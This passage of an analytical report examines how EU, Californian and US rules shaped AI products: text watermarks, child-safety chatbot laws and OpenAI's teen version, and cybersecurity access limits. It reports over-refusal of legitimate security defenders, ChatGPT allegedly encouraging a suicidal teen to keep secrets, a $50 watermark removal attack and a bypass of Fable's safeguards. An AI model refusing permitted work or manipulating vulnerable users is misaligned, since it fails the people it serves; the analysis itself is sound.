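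United Nations University calls Anthropic's choice a Brussels effect, on the grounds that one global version is simpler and cheaper. This is consistent with what Anthropic wrote. In Siegmann and Anderljung's terms, Anthropic seems to have put a high value on avoiding a second version and the mistakes that come with it, while OpenAI seems to have expected a worldwide watermark to cost it more. Neither company has published figures for either amount.

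The split also fits Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 forecast that the Act's disclosure rules would have only a weak effect outside the EU. Anthropic's decision alone would have suggested a stronger effect.

### Why images are different

OpenAI marks images worldwide, using two methods described in its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The first is provenance metadata, a signed record attached to the file, which follows an industry standard called C2PA. The second is Google's SynthID watermark, which OpenAI added in May 2026 to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its developer interface. OpenAI extended SynthID to audio on 31 July, two days before the European duty took effect. Anyone can use OpenAI's public tool to check images and audio.

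EU and California rules both cover images and audio, which OpenAI marks for everyone. Only the EU rules cover text, which OpenAI marks only in the EU. We would expect this pattern if a company extends a mark worldwide once enough large markets require it.

This explanation has two problems. OpenAI began attaching metadata to images in 2024, before either law's marking duty applied, so legal pressure can't be the whole reason. And Anthropic and Google both mark text worldwide, although only one of the two jurisdictions requires it.

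The medium probably matters more. A signal is easier to hide in an image's many pixels than in the few free word choices of a short text. Fake photographs also worry the public more than AI-written emails do, and fewer customers are likely to object to a mark on a picture than to one on a cover letter. Like X's different treatment of edited and generated images, OpenAI's decision seems to have depended on the function as much as on where the law applied. But the timing of the audio watermark suggests the laws affected when OpenAI added some of its marks.

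### Whether the watermark makes writing worse

Anthropic's explanation of its watermark offended some writers. The company had given "grey" and "overcast" as an example of two words where the choice usually matters little. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* quotes the reply of Jeff Jarvis, a journalism academic, that Anthropic "declares words fungible, language random, choice meaningless". It adds that a human writer may have any number of reasons for preferring one of the two words.

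Anthropic answers that the model would have settled such choices with a random number anyway. The watermark replaces that number with one that depends on the key and the preceding words, without making the model use a word it would not otherwise have considered. Kalina Bontcheva and Dino Pedreschi, two of the experts who led the drafting of the European code, also rejected the criticism. According to Uuk's summary of their comments, Bontcheva said quality suffers only in very short texts.

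The main evidence comes from Google's test of about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01%. In a separate study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. 404 Media objects that a chatbot user's thumbs-up is a poor measure of good writing. The criticism is fair because the test could miss changes that only a careful reader would notice. But it doesn't show that watermarked text is worse, and 404 Media concedes that its real objection is to AI-generated writing in general.

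The critics have a stronger case against green lists, which change the odds between words. A method like SynthID-Text can keep each word's overall chance the same, so a single answer should be no worse on average. It may still make answers more alike, because the same key and preceding words can repeatedly lead to the same choice, and ratings of individual answers would not reveal this.

### Marking text that the law exempts

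Article 50(2) does not require a mark when a system only assists with standard editing, and the Commission gives grammar correction as an example. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, argues that Anthropic marks edited text anyway because a model-level watermark can't distinguish a full draft from a corrected comma. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a press office that uses Claude to clean up or translate a statement its staff wrote, after which the statement carries an AI watermark.

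Anthropic's reply is convincing for light proofreading, because Claude mostly copies the person's words and has few choices in which to leave a pattern. Suppose it corrects 20 words in a 1,000-word essay, and 13 of the 20 are green. About 490 of the other 980 words should be green by chance. That makes 503 green words in total, compared with an expected 500, so *z* is about 0.2, far too low to trigger a detector.

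The objection is stronger for translation, because Claude chooses every word. A student who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English gets fully watermarked text, even though the ideas and structure are their own. Anthropic acknowledges that a mark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A teacher who took a positive result as proof of cheating would treat this student unfairly, which is close to the problem that worried OpenAI in 2024.

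The watermark also misses text that the law is meant to cover. CREATe, a university research centre, argues that marks of this type cover both too much and too little, since they often don't survive heavy rewriting or translation and are barely detectable in code. Removing a mark deliberately is not difficult either. Hamamoto describes an experiment in which researchers approximated a watermark's secret rule for less than $50 and then removed the mark more than 80% of the time. An attacker with the same knowledge can also add a company's watermark to text that its model didn't write.

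These errors affect more people when a company marks text worldwide. If a student in Ohio translates an essay with Claude, the text is watermarked even though no law there requires it, while ChatGPT would not add a watermark by default. The harm is limited for now because few people can run Anthropic's detector. But Anthropic plans to expand access, and a school that got the detector could also use it on essays students wrote earlier.

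## Child-safety rules for chatbots, and whether the law caused the changes

Anthropic and OpenAI both named the EU's AI Act when they explained their text watermarks. The cause of child-safety changes is harder to identify. Within a year, OpenAI wrote principles for teenage users, began estimating its users' ages and launched a separate version of ChatGPT for under-18s. It was also defending a lawsuit over a boy's death, facing questions from regulators and negotiating over a California law during that period.

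### What the two California laws require

California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duty covers users of every age and requires operators to have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

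A stricter bill in the same session, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of harm such as encouraging self-harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Because the test was what a chatbot could do, a prompt or filter that usually worked might not have been enough. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, fearing it would amount to a ban on chatbots for minors, and promised to work on another one the following year.

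The result, Adam's Law (SB 1119), replaces SB 243's three duties towards known minors with a much longer list. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that the definition of a companion chatbot depends on what a system can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too.

An operator that wants to treat adults and children differently has to find out which users are children. For apps, it will mostly rely on an age bracket from the phone's operating system. For websites, it will have to follow rules that California's attorney general is still finalising. The proposed rules accept facial analysis and government identification, but not a user's own statement of age. OpenAI mainly predicts age from a user's behaviour, which Eichen and Leong do not list among the accepted techniques, so it may need a further check for people who use ChatGPT in a browser.

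From July 2027, operators that allow child users must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. This duty could affect users outside California, because they would get the same model that was tested for Californian children. If testers find a problem before release, the developer can still retrain the model, though it may prefer to add a filter for teenagers.

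A prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost the operator of a popular chatbot $500 million. Independent audits start by 2029, but operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

The final text is milder than the version the committee analysed in July. That version would have required annual audits, given researchers access to audit data and allowed punitive damages. It would also have required operators to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. The final law requires operators to turn memory off by default, with exceptions for safety, for preferences such as educational settings, and for users aged 16 and over if the operator has suitable controls.

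SB 243's duties towards known minors appear to end on 1 January 2027, when Adam's Law takes effect, but most of the replacement duties don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California's chatbot laws will apparently not require companies to remind children to take breaks. If companies keep their reminders anyway, they will have some reason other than these two laws.

### Product features and a chatbot's manner

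A developer can meet many of the duties in Adam's Law without changing the model. Time limits, parental controls, notices that the user is talking to an AI, and limits on advertising are ordinary software features. So is the crisis procedure, which requires the operator to alert a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line when there is an imminent threat of suicide.

Other duties concern how the chatbot talks. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop it from:

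- expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child
- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child through a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- flattering the child out of proportion to the context
- discouraging breaks, or telling the child to hide their use of it.

Filters can catch some of this, such as the sentence "I love you too", but whether a reply is flattery depends on what came before it. "I'm proud of you" is a normal reply to a child who has finally understood fractions, but it is dangerous if the child has skipped dinner for the third night. The duties also conflict, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss feelings avoids encouraging reliance but may leave a distressed child with nobody to talk to. Training suits this kind of judgement better than a list of blocked phrases, but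 the law requires only "reasonable measures", so a developer could try a system prompt first.

Other jurisdictions regulate different things. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a suicide protocol and a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human, and it protects adults as well as children. SB 243 uses the same interval, so a three-hour reminder in Portugal would be evidence of American state law's influence, but not of California's in particular. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count New York, California and Hawaii as the states with such laws in force, with nine more to follow in 2027. The UK relies on its Online Safety Act, which covers standalone chatbots only in part, as Ofcom's investigation of Grok showed. Australia's industry codes have required age checks since March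 2026 for companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material. In China, the internet regulator's draft rules of December 2025 focused on emotional dependence. They proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion, and a human to take over when a user spoke of suicide.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI added its under-18 principles to the Model Spec, its behaviour specification, on 18 December 2025. Under these principles, ChatGPT should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals, encourage teenagers to seek support from people offline, and take extra care over self-harm, romantic roleplay, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed a draft.

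This was probably the deepest of OpenAI's changes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version from two months earlier, says that the company trains its models to follow the document, but that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Brandom (2025), in *OpenAI will apply new restrictions to ChatGPT users under 18*, had already reported that OpenAI promised to train ChatGPT not to flirt with minors. OpenAI therefore seems to have added the principles to the shared model through post-training. They are meant to apply to users aged 13 to 17, whatever their country. Experiments on trained models would be needed to find out whether training aimed at teenagers also affects replies to adults.

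OpenAI then added age prediction to ChatGPT on 20 January 2026. A separate model uses signals such as account age, usual hours of activity and the user's stated age. When it estimates that someone is under 18, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, depictions of self-harm and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. This is a service-layer change, which OpenAI delayed in the EU "to account for regional requirements".

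On 18 August 2026 OpenAI began moving under-18s into ChatGPT for Teens. The rollout was global and due to take two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. Most of the product consists of service-layer features: study tools, more frequent break reminders, quiet hours and alerts to parents. But OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also announced stricter rules for how ChatGPT talks to teenagers. It should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Lauren Jonas, who leads OpenAI's work on youth and families, added that the model should not call itself a friend. The change is therefore partly deep and partly shallow, and applies by default to one age group worldwide.

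OpenAI has not published how many teenagers its age prediction catches, so outsiders can't tell how many of them get these protections.

### Character.AI, Meta and Google

Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, took the most drastic step. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November, referring to news reports and questions from regulators. This was a service-layer change and required no new model.

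Meta announced changes to both its models' training and minors' access. After Reuters reported in August 2025 that internal guidelines had allowed romantic conversations with children, the company removed those passages. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta also promised to train its models to avoid flirtation and talk of self-harm with minors, and to keep minors away from user-made sexual roleplay characters. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide until a new version was ready, though they could still use its general assistant.

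Google opened its chatbot to teenagers in most countries in November 2023, with extra limits on subjects such as illegal drugs. That was almost two years before SB 243, so at least one large developer had set up separate rules for minors without a chatbot law.

### The order of events

The table combines the companies' announcements with the legislative histories in LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) and LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026).

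| Date | Lawsuits and official inquiries | Legislation | Company changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI (26th) | SB 243's author cites the lawsuit (27th) | Meta promises new training for minors |
| September 2025 | California's and Delaware's attorneys general write to OpenAI (5th); the Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies (11th) | Legislature passes SB 243 and AB 1064 | OpenAI announces a version for under-18s (16th) and launches parental controls |
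| October 2025 | | Newsom signs SB 243 and vetoes AB 1064 (13th) | OpenAI announces erotica for adults (14th); Character.AI announces its ban (29th) |
| November 2025 | OpenAI denies responsibility in the Raine case | New York's law takes effect (5th) | OpenAI publishes a teen safety blueprint (6th) |
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general write to AI developers | | OpenAI adds under-18 principles (18th) |
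| January 2026 | | SB 243 takes effect (1st); OpenAI backs a joint ballot measure (9th) | OpenAI starts age prediction (20th); Meta suspends teenagers' access to characters |
| February to May 2026 | | Senator Padilla introduces SB 1119 (17 February); Senate passes it 39–0 (19 May) | OpenAI shelves its plan for erotica (March) |
| July 2026 | | Assembly privacy committee approves SB 1119 (1st) | Meta announces alerts to parents |
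| August 2026 | | Assembly amends SB 1119 (17th and 28th); Legislature passes it (31st) | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens (18th) |
| September 2026 | | Newsom signs SB 1119 (10th) | |
| 2027 | | SB 1119 takes effect (1 January); most duties start (1 July) | |

ChatGPT for Teens came thirteen days before the Legislature passed Adam's Law, and more than ten months before most of the law's duties apply.

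### The case for lawsuits and strategy

One possible reading of this timeline is that the statutes did little to cause the changes. OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT because of a death, a lawsuit and the publicity around them, and then helped California write into law what the company was already doing or planning to do.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, encouraged him to keep his thoughts from his family and presented itself as the only one who understood him. OpenAI denies responsibility, but on the day the family sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The next day, Senator Steve Padilla (2025) cited the lawsuit in a letter urging colleagues to pass SB 243. The case therefore put pressure on both lawmakers and the company at the same time, which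 alone could explain why the law and the product became similar.

OpenAI also moved early. On 16 September 2025, three weeks after the lawsuit and before Newsom had signed either law, it announced that it would direct anyone it identified as under 18 to a version with stricter rules, HealthDay (2025) reported. Adam's father testified in the US Senate the same day about the harm chatbots can do. ChatGPT for Teens, which launched eleven months later, follows the same basic idea as the announcement.

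The changes also apply far beyond California, as one would expect if OpenAI feared lawsuits and bad publicity more than SB 243. One of the Model Spec's stated aims is to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm", which covers lawsuits and bad publicity as well as statutes.

OpenAI also had a part in making the rules. At the start of 2026, California faced two competing ballot initiatives on children and AI. That January, Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, announced that it and OpenAI would back a single measure instead. The measure included age checks, parental controls, and limits on emotional dependence and simulated romance. Other child-safety groups objected to the proposal and to settling the matter by ballot, and the two partners dropped it. The Assembly committee's analysis describes SB 1119 as an attempt to build on that initiative's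 framework. Some of the law therefore comes from a text that OpenAI had endorsed before any senator introduced the bill.

OpenAI then joined the negotiations over the bill. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI's policy chief worked with the bill's three authors and that the talks sometimes became heated. A year earlier, the company had favoured stopping state AI laws altogether. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved".

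The bill's treatment of memory suggests what a company could gain from such talks. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a letter asking Newsom to sign the bill, called memory integral to a safe experience for teenagers and praised lawmakers for preserving "responsible uses" of it. Since July, lawmakers had removed the strict rule on deleting conversations. Forlini's source would not identify the most disputed points, so there is no proof that OpenAI obtained this change, but the final rule suits its product better than the earlier one.

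OpenAI may also have wanted its competitors to bear the same costs, which Siegmann and Anderljung found to be a common motive for lobbying around American state rules. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it (*SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026). By the end of August, OpenAI was urging the governor to sign the bill and presenting ChatGPT for Teens as proof that it had put the commitment "into practice".

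Anthropic's position is similar in that lawmakers fitted the law around a policy it already had. Forlini writes that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it does not admit users under 18. It is not fully exempt, though, because the duty to check ages still applies to operators that exclude children.

### How a bill can matter before it passes

However, companies also prepare for laws they expect. When OpenAI announced its plans for teenagers on 16 September 2025, the Legislature had just passed SB 243 and AB 1064, and both were waiting for Newsom's decision. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the stricter bill, but the promise of a new bill gave OpenAI good reason to expect further rules. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) described the company's November blueprint as an attempt to get ahead of criticism and shape the norms while states and the US Senate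 considered bills. OpenAI also sponsored a ballot measure on child safety, so it clearly thinks regulation is likely.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million to build now. If the company waits and no law passes, it pays nothing. If a law does pass, it has to rebuild a finished product before the deadline, which costs $25 million. Building now is cheaper in expectation if the chance of a law is above 10/25, or 40%. After the Senate's 39–0 vote in May 2026, few people would have put the chance of SB 1119 becoming law below that, even given the earlier veto. But if the safeguard would also prevent $15 million in expected damages from lawsuits, building it saves money even when no law is in prospect, so it is hard to separate the two motives.

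Dates can't show whether the law caused the changes, because a company that anticipates a law may change its product first. The product's features are more useful evidence. If OpenAI designed ChatGPT for Teens with the bill in mind, the product should have features that the bill required and that the lawsuits and bad press gave OpenAI little reason to add.

| Requirement in the final Adam's Law | ChatGPT for Teens at launch |
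|---|---|
| No romantic interest | Included |
| No claim to be conscious or capable of emotion | Included |
| No encouragement to rely on it for emotional support | Included, as a rule against emotional dependence |
| No disproportionate flattery | Not mentioned |
| One hour per session and two hours a day by default | Not mentioned; break reminders and optional quiet hours instead |
| Memory off by default, with exceptions | Not mentioned; OpenAI defended memory as a safety feature |

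The rule about consciousness is the best sign of the bill's influence. The June version of SB 1119 already covered claims that a chatbot is sentient, conscious or human, and in August OpenAI presented its own rule as a step beyond its earlier limits on roleplay. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the 42 attorneys general had also complained about chatbots that act like people. On romance, the law seems to have followed OpenAI and its partner. OpenAI's principles covered romantic roleplay in December 2025 and the ballot measure covered it in January, but the committee's summary of the June bill doesn't list romantic interest among the forbidden behaviours.

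The time limits and the memory rule are the most distinctive parts of the law, and OpenAI announced neither at launch. They would reduce how much teenagers use ChatGPT or how useful they find it. OpenAI seems to have adopted early the parts of the bill that it already agreed with or that did little harm to its business, and to have waited for a law to require the rest.

On this evidence, the Raine case and the publicity probably explain why OpenAI acted in 2025 and did so worldwide. Pending bills probably influenced the timing and some of the wording. The hour limits will be a clearer test of the statute's effect. If they appear in July 2027 only for teenagers in California, the law will have produced local compliance. If teenagers in Portugal get them too, it will be hard to attribute the change to anything but American state law.

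Even a law that mostly copies existing practice can make that practice harder to abandon. OpenAI can revise its Model Spec at any time, but after July 2027 it cannot let ChatGPT flirt with fifteen-year-olds in California without risking penalties and lawsuits. Adam's Law also binds companies that have not faced a famous lawsuit or changed their strategy. Eichen and Leong note that Colorado also requires age estimation, in its case for any publicly available conversational AI, and that its draft rules would accept largely the same techniques. As more states adopt such rules, OpenAI's competitors will find it harder to avoid offering a version for teenagers.

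### What changed for adults

Chatbots also changed for adults, mostly without a law requiring it. 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writing in October 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. OpenAI had limited everyone because it could not reliably tell adults from children, or vulnerable adults from others.

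Altman's solution was to separate children from adults and loosen the limits for adults, including allowing "erotica for verified adults" from December. The announcement came a day after Newsom vetoed AB 1064. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan accused the company of choosing usage over safety in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). Under Altman's plan, better protection for children would have meant fewer limits for adults, because the same age check makes both possible.

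OpenAI delayed the looser mode twice, then put it on hold indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from staff, investors and advisers, while TechSpot reports that OpenAI said it wanted to focus on other products. Neither article gives a statute as the reason. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date and that the restrictions on erotic content remained. OpenAI does not appear to have revived the mode since.

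Some adults have ended up with the teenagers' version because OpenAI defaults to it when it is unsure of someone's age. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 users were teenagers, and the system caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 5% of adults, it would put 90 teenagers and 45 adults in the teenagers' version. A third of the people there would be adults. Adults can get out by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company. These mistakes happen wherever OpenAI uses age prediction, whether or not local law protects children from chatbots.

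Adam's Law could place another burden on adults in California, perhaps most of all on those who use adults-only services. If the law covers Claude, for example, Anthropic will have to establish that each Californian user is an adult. A pensioner in Fresno may then have to prove her age instead of just stating it, while nothing would change for the pensioner in Lisbon.

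## Cybersecurity rules and limits on what models will help with

Anthropic also checks the identity of some adult users because of cybersecurity risks. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief get in, so the company wants to know who is asking. The leading developers limit this kind of help for users everywhere, but so far no narrow cybersecurity law has clearly made a developer change a shared model.

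### Securing a product and attacking someone else's

Some cybersecurity laws require companies to secure their own products, and others forbid people to attack someone else's computers. Most of AI developers' duties under these laws concern product security, although a law against attacks might seem the more natural place to limit what a chatbot helps with.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most secure design duties start in December 2027. A chatbot's phone app and the servers it depends on probably count as a product under the Act, but a service that people reach only through a website mostly falls outside it. If attackers used a bug in the app to read people's conversations, the developer would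 probably have to report it. The Act has no rule on what the chatbot may teach a user about breaking into another company's network.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act goes further for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the Act's code of practice, those risks include large-scale cyberattacks, so developers must address misuse, but they can choose between training, filters and a restricted release.

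In July 2026, OpenAI's models caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. OpenAI responded to the incident by asking California to strengthen SB 53, its broad frontier-safety law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

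Laws on computer misuse mainly target the attacker. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the British Computer Misuse Act punish people who access computers without permission. The British Act also makes it an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for such a crime. A prosecutor could try to use this offence against an AI developer, but a general-purpose model's many lawful uses would make the case difficult. China's Cybersecurity Law bans programs made specifically for intrusion, which doesn't obviously describe a general-purpose model. Amendments in force since January 2026 mention AI, but only to promote it and call for closer monitoring of its risks.

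The newest American rule, an executive order of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before they release a model. It also told the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal laws against people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, and developers can decline the tests of their models' hacking ability (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The UK's AI minister made new pledges in October, but they are not law (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises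 greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, 2026). None of these American, European, British or Chinese rules lists the requests that a general-purpose model must refuse.

### How developers limit help with attacks

Developers limit help with attacks through trained refusals and classifiers, and give verified security professionals fuller access.

Anthropic took the most restrictive approach with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It offered the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*). In an external test, Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

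In the model's system card, a published account of its testing, Anthropic gives these hacking abilities as the reason for the restricted release. Its classifiers monitored three categories of use:

- activity that is almost never benign, such as developing computer worms
- high-risk work with some legitimate uses, such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw
- work that is usually legitimate but could cause harm, such as looking for flaws.

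The classifiers did not block anything, because Anthropic had already vetted the partners and wanted to let them work. For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block the first category and much of the second.

Two months later Anthropic sold a single model in two forms. It released Claude Mythos 5 to the vetted partners without the cybersecurity safeguards, and released Claude Fable 5 to everyone with the safeguards in place. When Fable's classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic calls the two products "configurations" of one model, so the hacking ability must still be in the weights behind Fable 5, and most of the difference between the products is in the service layer.

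The two groups of laws are also connected because someone who stole the weights would not get Fable's classifiers or Anthropic's identity checks. As long as developers keep their main safeguards outside the weights, the AI Act's duty to protect the model from theft may do more to prevent attacks than a rule on what a chatbot can answer.

OpenAI started its programme for verified defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026, alongside stronger basic safeguards for all users (OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). It later added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained further for defensive work and made less likely to refuse. The looser limits are partly in that version's weights, but most users never get access to it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI was expanding the programme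 to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered verified defenders "more precise safeguards" for tasks such as malware analysis.

| Limit | Main reason given | Who it affects | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access, February 2026 | Models' growing hacking ability | All users, with fuller access for verified defenders | Mostly service layer |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Usefulness for defensive work | Vetted users only | A separate set of weights |
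| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model's hacking ability | Everyone outside a small group of partners | Access controls |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Risk of misuse | All users worldwide | Classifiers, with some trained refusals |
| Fable 5's added classifier, July 2026 | A US government directive | All users worldwide | Classifier |

### Company judgement and government pressure

The companies seem to have acted on their own judgement at first. OpenAI's programme and the restricted release of Mythos Preview both came before the June executive order, and both companies gave their models' capabilities as the reason.

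The companies' written risk policies do not fully explain their decisions. A footnote in the Mythos Preview system card states that the decision to withhold the model did not stem from the requirements of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic named no law that required the decision either. It also had commercial reasons for caution, since an attack carried out with Claude could hurt its customers, which include banks and software companies.

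Laws may still have influenced the companies indirectly. The AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks had applied since August 2025. Anthropic's system card also defines catastrophic risk "for regulatory compliance purposes", with thresholds of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, close to those in California's SB 53. This is good evidence that a law affected the company's paperwork, but it doesn't show that a law determined who could use Mythos Preview.

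The events of June 2026 are much better evidence of government influence. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including the company's own foreign employees. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning implies that a company will do this when it can't separate its users and a mistake would have serious consequences.

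Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* also links the decision to the added safeguards. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* instead attributes Fable's return to nationality checks. Anthropic's announcement mentions no such checks, which would make little sense once the order on foreign nationals ended.

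One government's directive therefore prompted a change for users in every country. But it was an order to one company under export-control powers, rather than a narrow law like those on child safety or watermarking. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes it as the first known American use of these powers in this way. The directive limited who could use the models, not what they could help with. The safeguard Anthropic added was a classifier, so there is no sign that the weights changed.

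The new classifier may have done little to improve safety. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. If so, the classifier hardly hindered attackers, while it flagged more harmless requests from ordinary users during coding and debugging. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it tested, so other researchers could check the claim. The company says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute, but that this order did not meet that standard.

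Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, SC Media UK reports. After the order to Anthropic, a developer might well have hesitated to refuse even a voluntary request.

Suppose Canada banned AI products from writing ransomware, programs that lock a victim's files until they pay. In a clear case of this law changing a shared model, a developer would cite the law and retrain the model to refuse ransomware requests. Testers in Brazil would then find that the new model refused these requests even from vetted customers whose filters were off, although the previous model had answered them. No developer appears to have announced a change like this.

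### Why a user's country is a poor guide

A cyberattack, like a deepfake, usually harms someone other than the user. A block that applied only in France would not protect a hospital in Lyon from a criminal in Canada. Developers therefore have a good reason to apply a limit worldwide even if only one country, or none, requires it. This makes a worldwide limit on cybersecurity help weaker evidence of a law's influence than Claude's worldwide watermark was.

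The user's location also reveals little about intent. A security tester at a bank in Lagos and a thief in London may send the same request, and the tester needs the answer as much as the thief does. Unlike X's block on undressing edits, a worldwide block on helping users find software flaws would stop many people with a legitimate purpose, including those who repair the flaws. So developers try to separate users by identity and type of work.

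An organisation's country still has a small effect on whether it gets access. In October, Anthropic listed an organisation's legal environment among the factors that decide access, along with the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share that access. These factors have more to do with governments and diversion than with the applicant's honesty.

### Defenders who get refused

The most detailed figures on refusals come from a competition in which American students protect live computer systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests the students made to AI models, all for legitimate defence. The models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3.

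The models refused most often in some of the most important work. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off its weak points) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. These figures include evasive and very general answers, so the share of students' requests refused outright was smaller.

Campbell and colleagues put much of the emphasis on vocabulary, but most of the refusals in their study must have another explanation. The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Since the overall refusal rate was 12.2%, only about 5% of the requests can have contained such words. That is roughly 124 requests, which account for 38 of the 291 refusals. The researchers also found that they could predict refusals much better from the meaning of a whole request than from a list of suspicious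 words. Deleting a few words from a blocklist would therefore not solve much of the problem.

The models more often refused students who said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, and 11.6% of those that didn't. The rate reached 50% when a request contained both a suspicious word and such a claim, but by the same arithmetic that figure comes from only about ten requests. The models may have treated the claim as a trick, since attackers can type it too. A chatbot can't check a claim like "I'm on the blue team", which is a good reason to verify defenders outside the conversation.

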